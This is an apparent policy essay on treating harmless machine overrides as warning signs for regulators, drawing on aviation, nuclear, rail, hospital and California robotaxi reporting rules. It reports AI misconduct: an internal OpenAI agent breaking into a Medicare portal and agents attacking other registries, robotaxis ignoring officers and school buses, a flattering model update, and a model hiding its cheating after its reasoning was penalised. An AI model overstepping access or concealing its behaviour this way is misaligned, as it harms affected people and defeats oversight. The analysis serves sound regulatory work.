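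As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued until landing about 96 minutes later. The captain saw that his instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer. Then a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, noticed that the aircraft was diving. Whenever the first officer stopped trimming the nose up, the software trimmed it down again. After the third time, he said the column was too heavy to hold.

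The captain flipped two switches that cut off the electric trim, and the nose-down commands stopped. When he turned the trim back on a few minutes later, the commands returned almost at once. He cut the electric trim off again, and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta.

In the maintenance log he recorded that the airspeed and altitude displays had disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He didn't mention that the control column had been shaking, which he took to be a result of those faults, or that he had needed to cut off the trim. He also sent a report through the company's electronic system, which mentioned the trim "running to the wrong direction" but again left out the shaking and the trim cutoff. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30 the next morning. By then the same aircraft had crashed, at 06:31 according to the aviation website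 Code7700, killing all 189 people on board.

This was a strong warning, because the same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight and that crew had found what stopped it. Investigators listed the missing log entries as a contributing factor in the crash, because neither the engineers in Jakarta nor the next crew knew what had happened.

A duty to report to a regulator might not have helped. Indonesia already required operators to report serious incidents to KNKT with minimum delay, and the regulation's examples include system failures that could have made the aircraft difficult to control. This flight seems to qualify easily. However, only about seven and a half hours passed between the landing and the crash, most of them at night, so even a complete report might have gone unread until morning. A full entry in the log would have been more likely to help, since the engineers worked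 from it before the next departure.

Aviation Safety Network notes that the log had already recorded airspeed and altitude faults on the captain's display three times since October 26, and trim-failure lights twice. Engineers had attempted repairs several times. A rule about overrides would not have applied to these events, because they were faults in the data and the equipment rather than overrides.

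An override can predict an accident well and still not prevent it if the response is too weak. After the first MAX crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive in November 2018 that told pilots how to deal with the nose-down commands. Like the first remedy for the Airbus fault, it gave pilots new instructions but did not change the software. On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX received false angle-of-attack data shortly after take-off and also crashed, killing everyone on board.

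The MAX also shows that few harmless cases may come before an accident. If a fault causes harm in a fraction *p* of the cases in which it appears, an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* harmless cases will come before the first harmful one. A stop button whose failure injures someone one time in a hundred would fail harmlessly 99 times, on average, before the first injury. Investigators know of three MAX flights with this fault, and two of them crashed. Three flights are far too few for a reliable estimate, but if *p* were two thirds, the average would be half a harmless case before the first crash. The more likely a fault is to kill when it appears, the fewer harmless cases there are to learn from, so a regulator would have to be ready to act on a single report.

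### Qantas 72

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 feet. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport investigator, traces this to one of the three units that supply the aircraft with flight data. The unit had begun sending brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes, for the angle of attack and other measurements.

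To guard against spikes, the flight computers ignored any reading that jumped away from the others and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This nearly always worked, but it failed if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth and landed.

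The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, but the aircraft had flown on without any sudden movement. The fault disappeared whenever someone switched the unit off and on again, so it left little evidence. A third case followed in December 2008 on another Qantas aircraft, again with no pitch-down. The ATSB knew of only these three cases in more than 128 million hours of operation.

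The accident had a harmless forerunner in 2006, but the aircraft did nothing against its crew's wishes that time, so a rule that required reports only of overrides would not have covered it. A rule that covered any undetected corruption of flight data would have, although it might also have produced a great many reports about faults that never mattered.

At least 60 seated passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and the same fault would have caused far fewer injuries if they had all been wearing them. But the ATSB thought it very unlikely that this design flaw could have led to anything worse, so an alarming override is not always a sign that the aircraft could be lost.

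Faults can also recur without harming anyone. In February 2018 a Transavia France aircraft had angle-of-attack trouble on two successive days, with different crews, and BEA (2020), the French investigator, records no damage or other consequences. Such cases attract much less attention than the two Lion Air flights. Anyone who learns about precursors mainly from accident reports will overestimate how often harmless events lead to disaster, because investigators search the histories of crashed aircraft much more thoroughly than those of other aircraft.

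### Heinrich's ratio

To avoid that bias, one would need to start with all the harmless events and see what followed. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the most famous attempt at something like this. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers later drew this as a triangle and inferred that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base would also reduce the major injuries at the top.

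Even if harmless events are 300 times as common as serious ones, that ratio doesn't show whether they have the same causes. A warehouse may record hundreds of bruised fingers for every forklift death, but giving workers gloves to prevent the bruises would not prevent the deaths. Heinrich's claim was more careful than the way people used it, because he was writing about accidents of the same kind. The safety consultant Fred Manuele later objected that Heinrich's original records had not survived, so nobody can check how Heinrich arrived at the numbers.

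Later studies disagree about whether minor and serious events share causes. In 1992, Simo Salminen and colleagues compared fatal and non-fatal work accidents in Finland and concluded that the two tended to have different causes. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf reached nearly the opposite conclusion about British railways. They sorted causes into 21 types, and the proportions of only three differed significantly between near misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths.

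These findings can both be right. The railway study looked at one industry with a limited number of ways for things to go wrong, whereas accidents at work range from slips on the stairs to explosions. If this difference explains the results, harmless events are informative when they involve the same machine doing the same thing, such as overrides by one model of delivery robot. They are much less informative when different kinds are combined into a total, such as all "AI incidents" in a country.

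A company's incident total can be a misleading guide to its risk of serious accidents. In 2000, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large American airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. Fatal crashes are so rare that this pattern may be partly due to chance, but it is still a reason for regulators not to rank companies by the number of overrides they report.

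Wei and Heim apply similar ratios to AI. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, and an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They reason that near misses may be just as valuable for AI if the proportions are similar. They also cite a 1999 study which found that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events. That finding is more relevant than the ratios, which only show that there would be many reports to read.

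### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

Since 1979, analysts in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program have assessed how close individual events came to damaging a reactor's core. They use the event reports that plants must file, including those on automatic shutdowns.

They begin with a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core, with a probability for each failure. They then set the probability of each failure that occurred to 1, leave the other probabilities unchanged, and recalculate. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, given what went wrong.

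Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators does not start. Both failures have happened, so each is given a probability of 1. If, to use invented numbers, the second generator fails once in 20 attempts and the staff would then fail to cool the core by other means once in 100, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000. The programme counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

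In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. The lining held, and nobody was hurt. For a condition that persists over time, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They estimated an increase of about 6 in 1,000 for Davis-Besse, which is 6,000 times the threshold for a precursor.

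This method avoids the main problem with Heinrich's triangle because it doesn't assume that every harmless event is a small version of a disaster. An event scores highly only if little else stood between it and serious damage. A paper cut would score zero, and a protective stop by a robot arm would score very low because the protection worked.

Its scores are hard to check because American power reactors have had so few core accidents. However, one incident closely resembled a later accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off the emergency cooling. They found the problem in time to prevent core damage. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence at Three Mile Island melted about half the core.

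For the hospital robot that ignored its stop button, suppose someone is in its path on 1 occasion in 50 and its sensors miss a person 1 time in 20. The conditional probability of hitting someone is then 1 in 1,000. The hospital would need to know how busy its corridors are, and the manufacturer would need to know how often the sensors fail. A report without such exposure data could not be scored.

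The multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent. This may be roughly true in a robot with separate parts for detecting people and obeying the button. But if a single learned model handles both, whatever made it ignore the stop signal might also stop it from noticing the nurse. If the two always failed together, the sensors would offer no extra protection, and the true figure would be 1 in 50. An override in a learned system may therefore be a more serious warning than the usual calculation implies, but nobody yet knows by how much.

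### What is known about learned systems

No published dataset appears to link earlier overrides or refusals by learned systems to later harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) partly explains why. Existing AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and public information, and do not systematically record what an investigator would need to identify causes, such as logs of the system's actions or its reasoning text. Without knowing the causes, an investigator can't tell whether two similar events came from the same fault.

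Waymo's recalls are probably the closest thing to a record of this kind. The school-bus violations and the closed-lane events both continued after recalls, so overrides predicted more overrides of the same kind. So far, they have not predicted injuries. The crash on May 8 followed an override, but to tell whether harmless cases had given warning of it, one would need to know how many times officers had previously stopped Waymo's cars and how often the cars had then driven on.

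Software updates complicate any such count. The Airbus and Boeing faults stayed in place for months or years, so a report about one flight was still relevant to the next. An AI provider may replace the software within days, after which a report of an earlier override describes a system no longer in use. Retraining can also change behaviour unintentionally. Ezell and colleagues describe an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025 that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that this was the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. The example did not involve a safety-critical machine, but it shows why a year of good behaviour by one version is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

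In other ways, updates make an early override more informative. An update brings a new fault to the whole fleet at about the same time, so the date of the first override narrows the search for a cause. Waymo's monitoring detected the first school-bus violation 33 days after the release that caused it, and engineers could compare that release with the previous one. Airlines, by contrast, had up to 22 months to replace the sensors on some of their Airbus aircraft.

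A provider can also replay the recording of an override through the updated software to see whether the system now obeys. If it still drives past the bus, the old report is clearly still relevant. If it stops, that is encouraging, but the update may have fixed only that scene and not the underlying fault. Similarly, the flat plates of 2012 dealt with one suspected cause of stuck vanes, but the software still accepted the readings from the next two vanes that froze.

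## Whether a trigger can be defined that yields useful reports

A regulator can use harmless overrides as warnings only if it can distinguish them from everything else that machines do. California has been trying for over a decade to write a rule that does this for self-driving cars, and it abandoned its first attempt in 2026.

### Disengagement reports

Companies testing self-driving cars in California used to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual report of *disengagements*. A disengagement occurred when a car left autonomous mode during a test because the test driver took control or the system gave up control. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

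The companies counted different things. The regulation covered disengagements that followed a technology failure and those where safe operation required the driver to take control. To decide whether safety required a takeover, a company has to guess what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to help it decide. Its first report listed 341 disengagements, although it said its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year.

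Apple changed how it counted takeovers within a single reporting year. Until mid-2018 it counted nearly every takeover, about 69,500 in roughly 24,000 miles. It then counted only those it considered important, and reported 28 in about 56,000 miles. The rate fell from about three per mile to one per 2,000 miles, a drop too large and sudden to be explained by better cars alone.

Even a consistent count of disengagements would have been hard to interpret. A company looked worse if it told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, or if it tested in central San Francisco rather than on empty suburban roads. The count was also a poor measure of obedience, because a driver who takes over has usually not given the car an instruction first. Cars without a test driver produce no driver disengagements, which are the most informative kind.

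In December 2025 the California DMV proposed to drop the measure. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department agreed with commenters who wanted to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". Its *Final Statement of Reasons* states that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is broader than the regulation's own definition and much broader than Google's reading of it. If the regulator and the companies understood the rule so differently, the reported numbers were not comparable.

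The main problem in this case was a trigger that depended on an unverifiable guess about what would have happened otherwise. Opponents of event triggers could cite the case as proof that such triggers produce noise, but a trigger based on something that a log or a witness can confirm might do better. California's new rules contain several triggers of this kind.

### What California counts now

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state approved on April 28, 2026, replaces reports of disengagements with reports of system failures, immobilizations and hard braking, and adds a monthly report of miles travelled. A company with nothing to report must say so, which lets the department distinguish a month without reportable events from a missing report. These duties begin 120 days after the new rules take effect, in late August 2026 at the earliest, so there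 is very little data yet.

A *system failure* is a malfunction that keeps the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The company must report a system failure if a test driver took over because of it, whatever the company's simulations predict would have happened otherwise. This rules out the filter that Google used. The report gives the time, the place and a cause, in language a non-technical person can understand.

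This is a much narrower trigger than a disengagement, but it still depends on the company's judgement of whether there was a malfunction. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car has started to pass a stopped school bus. If no part had broken, as in Waymo's school-bus violations, the company could argue that its car had performed as programmed. The department could reply that the definition includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". Either way, they would have to settle the cause before they knew whether the event was reportable, a problem the nuclear and aviation triggers avoid.

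An *immobilization* occurs when a car with no driver stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Among other things, the company must report how long the car was stopped, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle, interfering with an emergency scene or standing on railway tracks. It must also report whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other. These details help the DMV tell a nuisance from a danger without having to ask the company. But if an officer waves a car forward and it waits five minutes before driving off by itself, this is not an immobilization, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it.

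The *hard braking* trigger requires almost no judgement. It applies when a car in autonomous mode, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. A computer can find every such event in the logs, and two companies applying the rule to the same log should get the same answer.

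The trigger is precise, but it counts a car that brakes hard to avoid a child along with one that brakes for a shadow. The report partly makes up for this by including the kind of object the system perceived, with "no recognized object" as one of the options. A rise in that category would be worth investigating, though a single entry would mean little. The speed limit also excludes many city streets. Hard braking is a poor sign of disobedience, because a car that ignores an officer's signal to stop typically doesn't brake at all.

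Companies report the miles each car travels, separately for tests with and without a driver. This *exposure data* turns the number of reports into a rate. Ten immobilizations in 10,000 miles is 100 times the rate of ten in a million miles.

These monthly duties apply to companies with testing permits. For commercial service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to deploy fully driverless cars to report its crashes, hard braking, immobilizations and test miles. The department can therefore use the counts to decide whether a car is ready for the public. This use is more demanding than spotting trends, and it gives companies a stronger reason to keep the counts low.

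### When a car ignores an officer

Two other parts of the California rules test more directly whether a car does what people tell it to do.

Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car commit an apparent traffic offence has been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to its manufacturer. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman explained that officers could previously issue citations only to a licensed person, and these cars have no driver. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer believed that the car's driving posed a danger and marked the notice for priority review.

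The notice mainly covers traffic offences under the Vehicle Code and local traffic ordinances. It can also cover disobedience, because the Vehicle Code makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a lawful order from a uniformed officer. A manufacturer might argue that software that failed to recognize a hand signal did not disobey wilfully, but an officer could often avoid that argument by citing a different offence, such as failing to yield to an emergency vehicle.

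More importantly, officers need not record what they told the car to do. They must identify the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate, and confirm that the car was driving itself. A notice for running a red light may therefore look much like one for driving past an officer who is holding up his hand. Adding a box for "ignored an officer's direction" would let the DMV count overrides separately with almost no extra work.

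In other respects the notice is well designed. The officer triggers it, so it does not depend on the company noticing the event or choosing to report it. The officer has to say only what the car did, and the department can then demand the video, audio and braking commands to find out why. In November, a Waymo car tried to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280. Of all the California measures, only a notice from one of the officers was likely to record this as a failure to obey. The car had no test driver and did not get stuck in a lane, and a record of any hard braking would not have shown that it had failed to follow the patrol cars.

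The clearance order is a more direct test of obedience because it applies to commands unrelated to traffic offences. When an emergency official, such as a firefighter or police dispatcher, sends the company a message identifying an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars already inside the area must leave, and that the department may restrict or suspend the company's permit if they do not.

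The company has two minutes to issue the direction, but the rules set no deadline for its cars to leave the area. A company could send the direction after 90 seconds and meet the limit even if one of its cars then stood in front of a fire station for 15 minutes. After receiving complaints that its draft went beyond the statute, the department changed the definition of the area to match the statute's wording, under which the company "must issue direction" to its fleet.

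The testing rules also don't require regular reports on how cars respond to these orders. A car that gets stuck in a lane will appear among the immobilizations, and the department can always ask for information, but nobody has to count the orders or the cars that stayed. This is a missed opportunity, because few instructions to AI systems are so easy to count. The company knows when the message arrived, when it directed the fleet, which cars were inside the area and when each one left. It could calculate the share of cars that left within, say, five minutes, which would measure obedience far better than disengagements did.

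The rules also settle whose instructions take priority during a traffic stop. A company's remote staff must follow the officer's commands and may not move the car unless an officer directs them to.

In October 2026 California enacted SB 1246. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), the law allows local fines of up to $10,000, starting in 2028, when driverless cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. Moon (2026) describes the same threshold in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, presents the bill as a way to strengthen communication between the companies and first responders and to set standards for remote operations.

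The 30-minute penalty is based on obstruction and has little to do with whether a car follows instructions. A company could be fined if its car broke down in front of an ambulance for 31 minutes, even if nobody had told the car to move, while a car that failed to follow a firefighter's repeated orders for 29 minutes would not reach the threshold.

| Measure | Trigger | Deadline | Does ignoring an officer count? |
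|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction | Monthly, around the 15th | Only if a malfunction caused it and a test driver took over |
| Immobilization | A driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to retrieve or drive it | Monthly, around the 15th | Only if the car is stuck |
| Hard braking | Braking above the set thresholds | Monthly, by the 30th | No |
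| Noncompliance notice | An officer sees an apparent traffic offence | 72 hours, or 24 for priority review | Yes, if the officer cites it as an offence |
| Clearance order | A message from an emergency official | Two minutes to direct the fleet; no regular report | Yes, for orders to leave or avoid an area |
| SB 1246 penalty | Obstructing emergency responders for over 30 minutes | From 2028 | Only if the obstruction lasts long enough |

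Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the new reporting duties overlap with NHTSA's crash reports and with other state and local requirements. The overlap is mostly in crashes, so the noncompliance notice and the clearance order add to what is already reported.

### Automatic brakes and circuit breakers

Railways and electricity companies have had to count automatic interventions for years, and have found ways to do so without a separate report on each one. Both use equipment that acts faster than people can and sometimes acts wrongly, though it doesn't normally use machine learning.

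Most main railway lines in the United States that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials have *positive train control*. This system brakes a train automatically if the driver is about to go too fast, enter a work zone without permission or pass a stop signal. In these cases it overrides the driver, as its designers intended. Under 49 U.S.C. 20157, railways must periodically report how many times the system intervened and how many of those interventions probably prevented an accident. They must also report how often it failed to start up, cut out during a journey or otherwise malfunctioned.

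The same reports include the number of attempted start-ups and the miles that trains travelled under the system's control. A railway with 50 failed start-ups in 1,000 attempts has a worse problem than one with 100 in 10,000, although it has half as many failures.

Counting the intended stops is useful even though the equipment worked. If they double on one stretch of line, the drivers may be approaching a speed restriction too fast, perhaps because a sign is missing. The regulator can see such an increase from a total, and could do the same with designed refusals by AI systems.

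Electricity companies go further and calculate an error rate. A *protective relay* detects a fault on a power line, such as one caused by a fallen tree, and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. A relay can fail to act, act too slowly or disconnect a healthy line. Companies in North America report these misoperations, along with the total number of operations, to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the reliability standards for the grid. The misoperation rate, which is the number of misoperations divided by the total number of operations, fell from about 10 percent in the mid-2010s to about 7 percent by around 2020.

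That is a considerable improvement, but a rate can change for reasons unrelated to the relays. Storms cause many faults, and relays handle most of them correctly. If a fleet of relays makes 70 mistakes in 700 operations one year and 80 mistakes in 1,000 operations in a stormier year, its error rate falls from 10 percent to 8 percent even though it made more mistakes. It is best to publish the numbers of mistakes and operations along with the rate.

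NERC's standards also give companies 120 days after a breaker operates to decide whether the relay misoperated. This separates the question of what happened, which is a matter of record, from the question of whether it should have happened, which engineers have time to work out. California's system-failure trigger combines the two questions. A company running AI systems could similarly log every instruction that a system did not carry out and classify the events afterwards. Only the most dangerous events would need a quick report.

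The comparison is weaker for relays that fail to act, since there may be no breaker operation to record. Engineers usually find out when another relay further along the line disconnects a larger area. An AI system that overrides an instruction may leave even less trace, particularly if it never registered the instruction. So a rule that relies on the system's own log would miss some failures of perception.

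### An invented example with 200 hospital robots

The following figures are invented, and real ones could be very different. They show how much a few filters can reduce the number of reports, and which reports they can wrongly remove.

Suppose a company has 200 delivery robots in a group of hospitals, and each receives 500 instructions a day. If the robots fail to carry out 1 percent of those 100,000 instructions, there are 1,000 non-compliance events a day. Nearly all would be refusals, typically because a lift is crowded or a patient has stepped in front of the robot. If every event had to be reported, this one fleet would generate 365,000 reports a year, more than a regulator's staff could read.

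The first filter removes designed refusals, which are assumed to be 98 percent of the total. The second keeps only events that put a person at risk, assumed to be one in ten of the remainder. The third keeps only those in which the robot ignored a stop command given at least twice, assumed to be one in 200.

| Events that remain | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions not carried out | 1,000 | 365,000 |
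| After removing designed refusals | 20 | 7,300 |
| With a person at risk | 2 | 730 |
| With a repeated stop command ignored | 0.01 | About 4 |

A regulator can handle four reports a year. Even if a country had 20,000 such robots, the regulator would receive about one report a day. An event trigger therefore need not overwhelm the regulator with reports of protective stops.

But these filters would also exclude the incident in which the robot rolled on for ten metres after a nurse pressed its stop button. That incident fails the second filter because nobody was in the robot's way, and the third because the nurse pressed the button only once. Requiring that a person be at risk makes reporting depend on luck again, though less than requiring an injury does.

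The trigger should therefore drop the second filter for stop commands. If one in 200 of the 20 undesigned events a day involves a repeated stop command, whether or not anyone is nearby, the 200 robots would generate about 37 reports a year. That is ten times as many as before but still fewer than one a week. The 20,000 robots would generate about 3,650 a year, which would require several staff or a rule that lets a company combine events with the same cause on the same software version after it has reported the first.

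The third filter makes more sense for spoken commands than for button presses. A robot may mishear a shouted "stop" in a noisy ward, so it is reasonable to treat this as an override only if the robot also ignores a second shout. A button press is unambiguous, so one ignored press should be enough. Including single presses would raise the number of reports, but the regulator ought to know if a hospital's stop buttons often fail on the first press.

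California's hard-braking rule is a possible model for the trigger. A robot cannot stop instantly, so the law could require a report if the robot is still moving two seconds after someone presses the button. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, a robot covers three metres in that time. At that speed, the one that rolled for ten metres would have kept moving for more than six seconds, which would require a report whatever the cause. A faster or heavier machine would need a different limit, which regulators could base on the stopping distance in its documentation.

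The company should report the other events as periodic counts, such as the monthly number of designed refusals, by type, and of undesigned events. It should also include a line or two about each of the two events a day that put someone at risk without involving a stop command. One of these might be a robot that would not move out of the way of a patient on a trolley, which no stop-button rule would cover.

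The count is of little use without exposure data, which here means the number of stop commands the robots received. Suppose four of each robot's 500 daily instructions are stop commands. The fleet then receives 292,000 stop commands a year, and the 37 it ignored amount to about one in 8,000. If a smaller fleet also ignored 37 in a year but had received only 29,200, its rate would be ten times as high, even though the raw totals would be the same. Miles or hours would be a poor substitute for the number of stop commands, because a robot that travels all night through empty corridors may never receive one.

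Regulators should also treat rare and common events differently. The fleet averages about three ignored stop commands a month, or 37 a year. If they occur independently, chance alone would produce six or more in about one month out of twelve. A regulator who investigated every doubling would be investigating chance variation about once a year for each fleet, so for events this rare it is better to read the individual reports. By contrast, the fleet makes about 29,400 designed refusals a month, and chance would typically move that total by only about 170, or 0.6 percent. Refusals cluster on busy days, so the real variation would be larger, but a sudden 10 percent rise after a software update would still be noticeable.

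This approach works best for instructions that a machine can time and count, such as a button press or a message ordering cars out of an area, because they leave a clear record. Spoken requests to a robot with a language model are harder to count. If a nurse says "could you wait a moment?" and, five seconds later, "actually, never mind", it is unclear whether the robot has received one instruction, two or none. Two companies could count such exchanges differently and report very different refusal rates for equally obedient robots, as carmakers once did with disengagements. A first version of the rule could exclude ordinary conversation and cover only buttons, standard signals and a short list of spoken commands such as "stop".

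## Whether operators will notice events and report them truthfully

The hypothetical hospital fleet ignored 37 stop commands a year, but a regulator would hear of all 37 only if the company noticed every one and described it honestly. A company may instead miss an event, notice it but tell nobody, or file a report that omits important details. These failures need different remedies, because a fine does nothing about an event nobody noticed, and better logs don't help if the company withholds what they contain.

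### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

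| Date | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By August 12 | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| September 10 | 83 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | 84 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily sweep |
| September 15 | 88 | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
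| September 19 | 92 | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Apparently nobody at either organization knew about the breach for most of the first 54 days. OpenAI found it by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began this review after its models had attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI might never have done the review if that attack hadn't happened.

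OpenAI knew about the incident on August 12 but did not tell Australia for another 29 days. Fischer and Presta note that the company later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A 72-hour reporting limit starting on August 12 would have required OpenAI to tell Australia 26 days sooner.

The email was not false. It explained that an OpenAI model had found a way into the server, and it offered evidence and a briefing. But it called the event a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, so it was easy to mistake for a routine tip. The government's own handling then added nine days before the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach. The recipient of a report can also have its own reasons for keeping it quiet. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would seek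 OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

### What the records need to show

OpenAI could do its review only because it still had its records from June. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the evidence would have disappeared on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the other attack.

The records should show that a person gave an instruction, whether the system received it, and what it did next. For the hospital robot that did not stop when someone pressed its stop button, a command log should record when the button was pressed and, separately, when the robot's controller received the signal. If the log records the press but not the receipt, the signal probably got lost on the way. If it records both, the robot's speed, position, sensor readings and current task over the next few seconds should show whether it tried to brake. Engineers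 can use the software version to identify which release to test and which other robots are running it.

The log should also record the time of any takeover. If a second nurse grabbed the robot and held it, an investigator who didn't know this might conclude that the robot had eventually obeyed.

The button should have its own recorder, since the software may never register the press, but the two recorders' clocks may disagree. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reporting incidents in systems with many parts. If the clocks differ by three seconds, a robot that stopped after one second can appear to have taken four, and one that took four can appear to have stopped after one. A rule that requires a report when a robot takes more than two seconds to stop could then include the first robot and miss the second.

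For software agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs can include the reasoning text that many models produce before they act, which may show whether the agent registered an instruction and how it handled it. But a developer that trains a model to produce inoffensive reasoning may make this evidence less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalizing a model for reasoning about how to cheat could lead it to hide the cheating.

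Ezell and colleagues also distinguish what a company should put in a report from what it should keep and hand over on request. This division is sensible because an agent's full history can contain a user's private messages, which most reports won't need.

The law has to require operators to keep records in advance, since nobody knows at the time which records will matter. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder worked properly, but it kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the crew's conversation during the event before investigators could retrieve it.

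The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record logs automatically and companies to keep them for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the Medicare breach. But Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify fields for an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory, or tasks it passes to another agent. They add that six months may pass before anyone recognizes an attack carried out in small steps. Keeping records longer reduces privacy, especially in a hospital, where a robot's cameras film patients. One compromise would be to keep the command log and software version for several years, because they are small and mostly impersonal, and to delete video after a few months unless someone has flagged an event.

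### Tracing an event to an agent

An AI agent on a network has nothing like the licence plate that lets police identify a driverless car, so to a website's owner it may look like any other visitor. This is partly why researchers and OpenAI could not agree about what the company's agents had done at the RubyGems software registry.

GovAI recommends more reliable attribution, among other changes. For example, a developer's network could attach an identifier to everything its agents send out, with a digital signature so that nobody else can forge it. The developer would keep a log linking each identifier to a model version, a task and the person who started the task. A victim could then give the developer the identifier and the time, and the developer could find the run. The network has to add the identifier because an agent that has gone outside its limits can't be relied on to label itself.

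It is usually clear which robot moved but not what made it move. The command to keep moving might have come from a learned model, older navigation software, a remote worker or an intruder. Only the first may be a fault in the AI system, so the log needs to record the source of every command, including those from people.

### Silence in American hospitals

Most industries can't measure how many events go unreported, because nobody counts them independently. American hospitals are an exception. The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) identified cases in which treatment had harmed patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded them.

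HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that these systems captured 14 percent of harm events. HealthExec's *OIG* breaks down the other 86 percent. Staff did not think the event was reportable in 61 percent of all harm events, and in the remaining 25 percent they did not report a kind of event they commonly reported. Staff reported only 2 of the 18 most serious events, which caused death or permanent disability.

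These figures suggest that staff failed to report more events through misunderstanding than through concealment, although people asked afterwards why they did not report something may prefer the more innocent answer. The figures also count against the argument that reporting thresholds should be based on harm because harm is easy to recognize. Even when a patient died, the nurses and doctors had to recognize that an error or accident, rather than the illness, had caused the death.

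HHS OIG published the follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, in July 2025. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the inspectors found 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, and that hospitals had not captured 49 percent of them. Again, staff either had not considered the missed events harmful or had not been required to disclose them.

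Some of the apparently large improvement since the 2012 study may be due to a wider count. ADvancing States' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that the newer study also gave hospitals credit for events that other surveillance systems had picked up. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals passed on few of the events they had captured to federal and state authorities.

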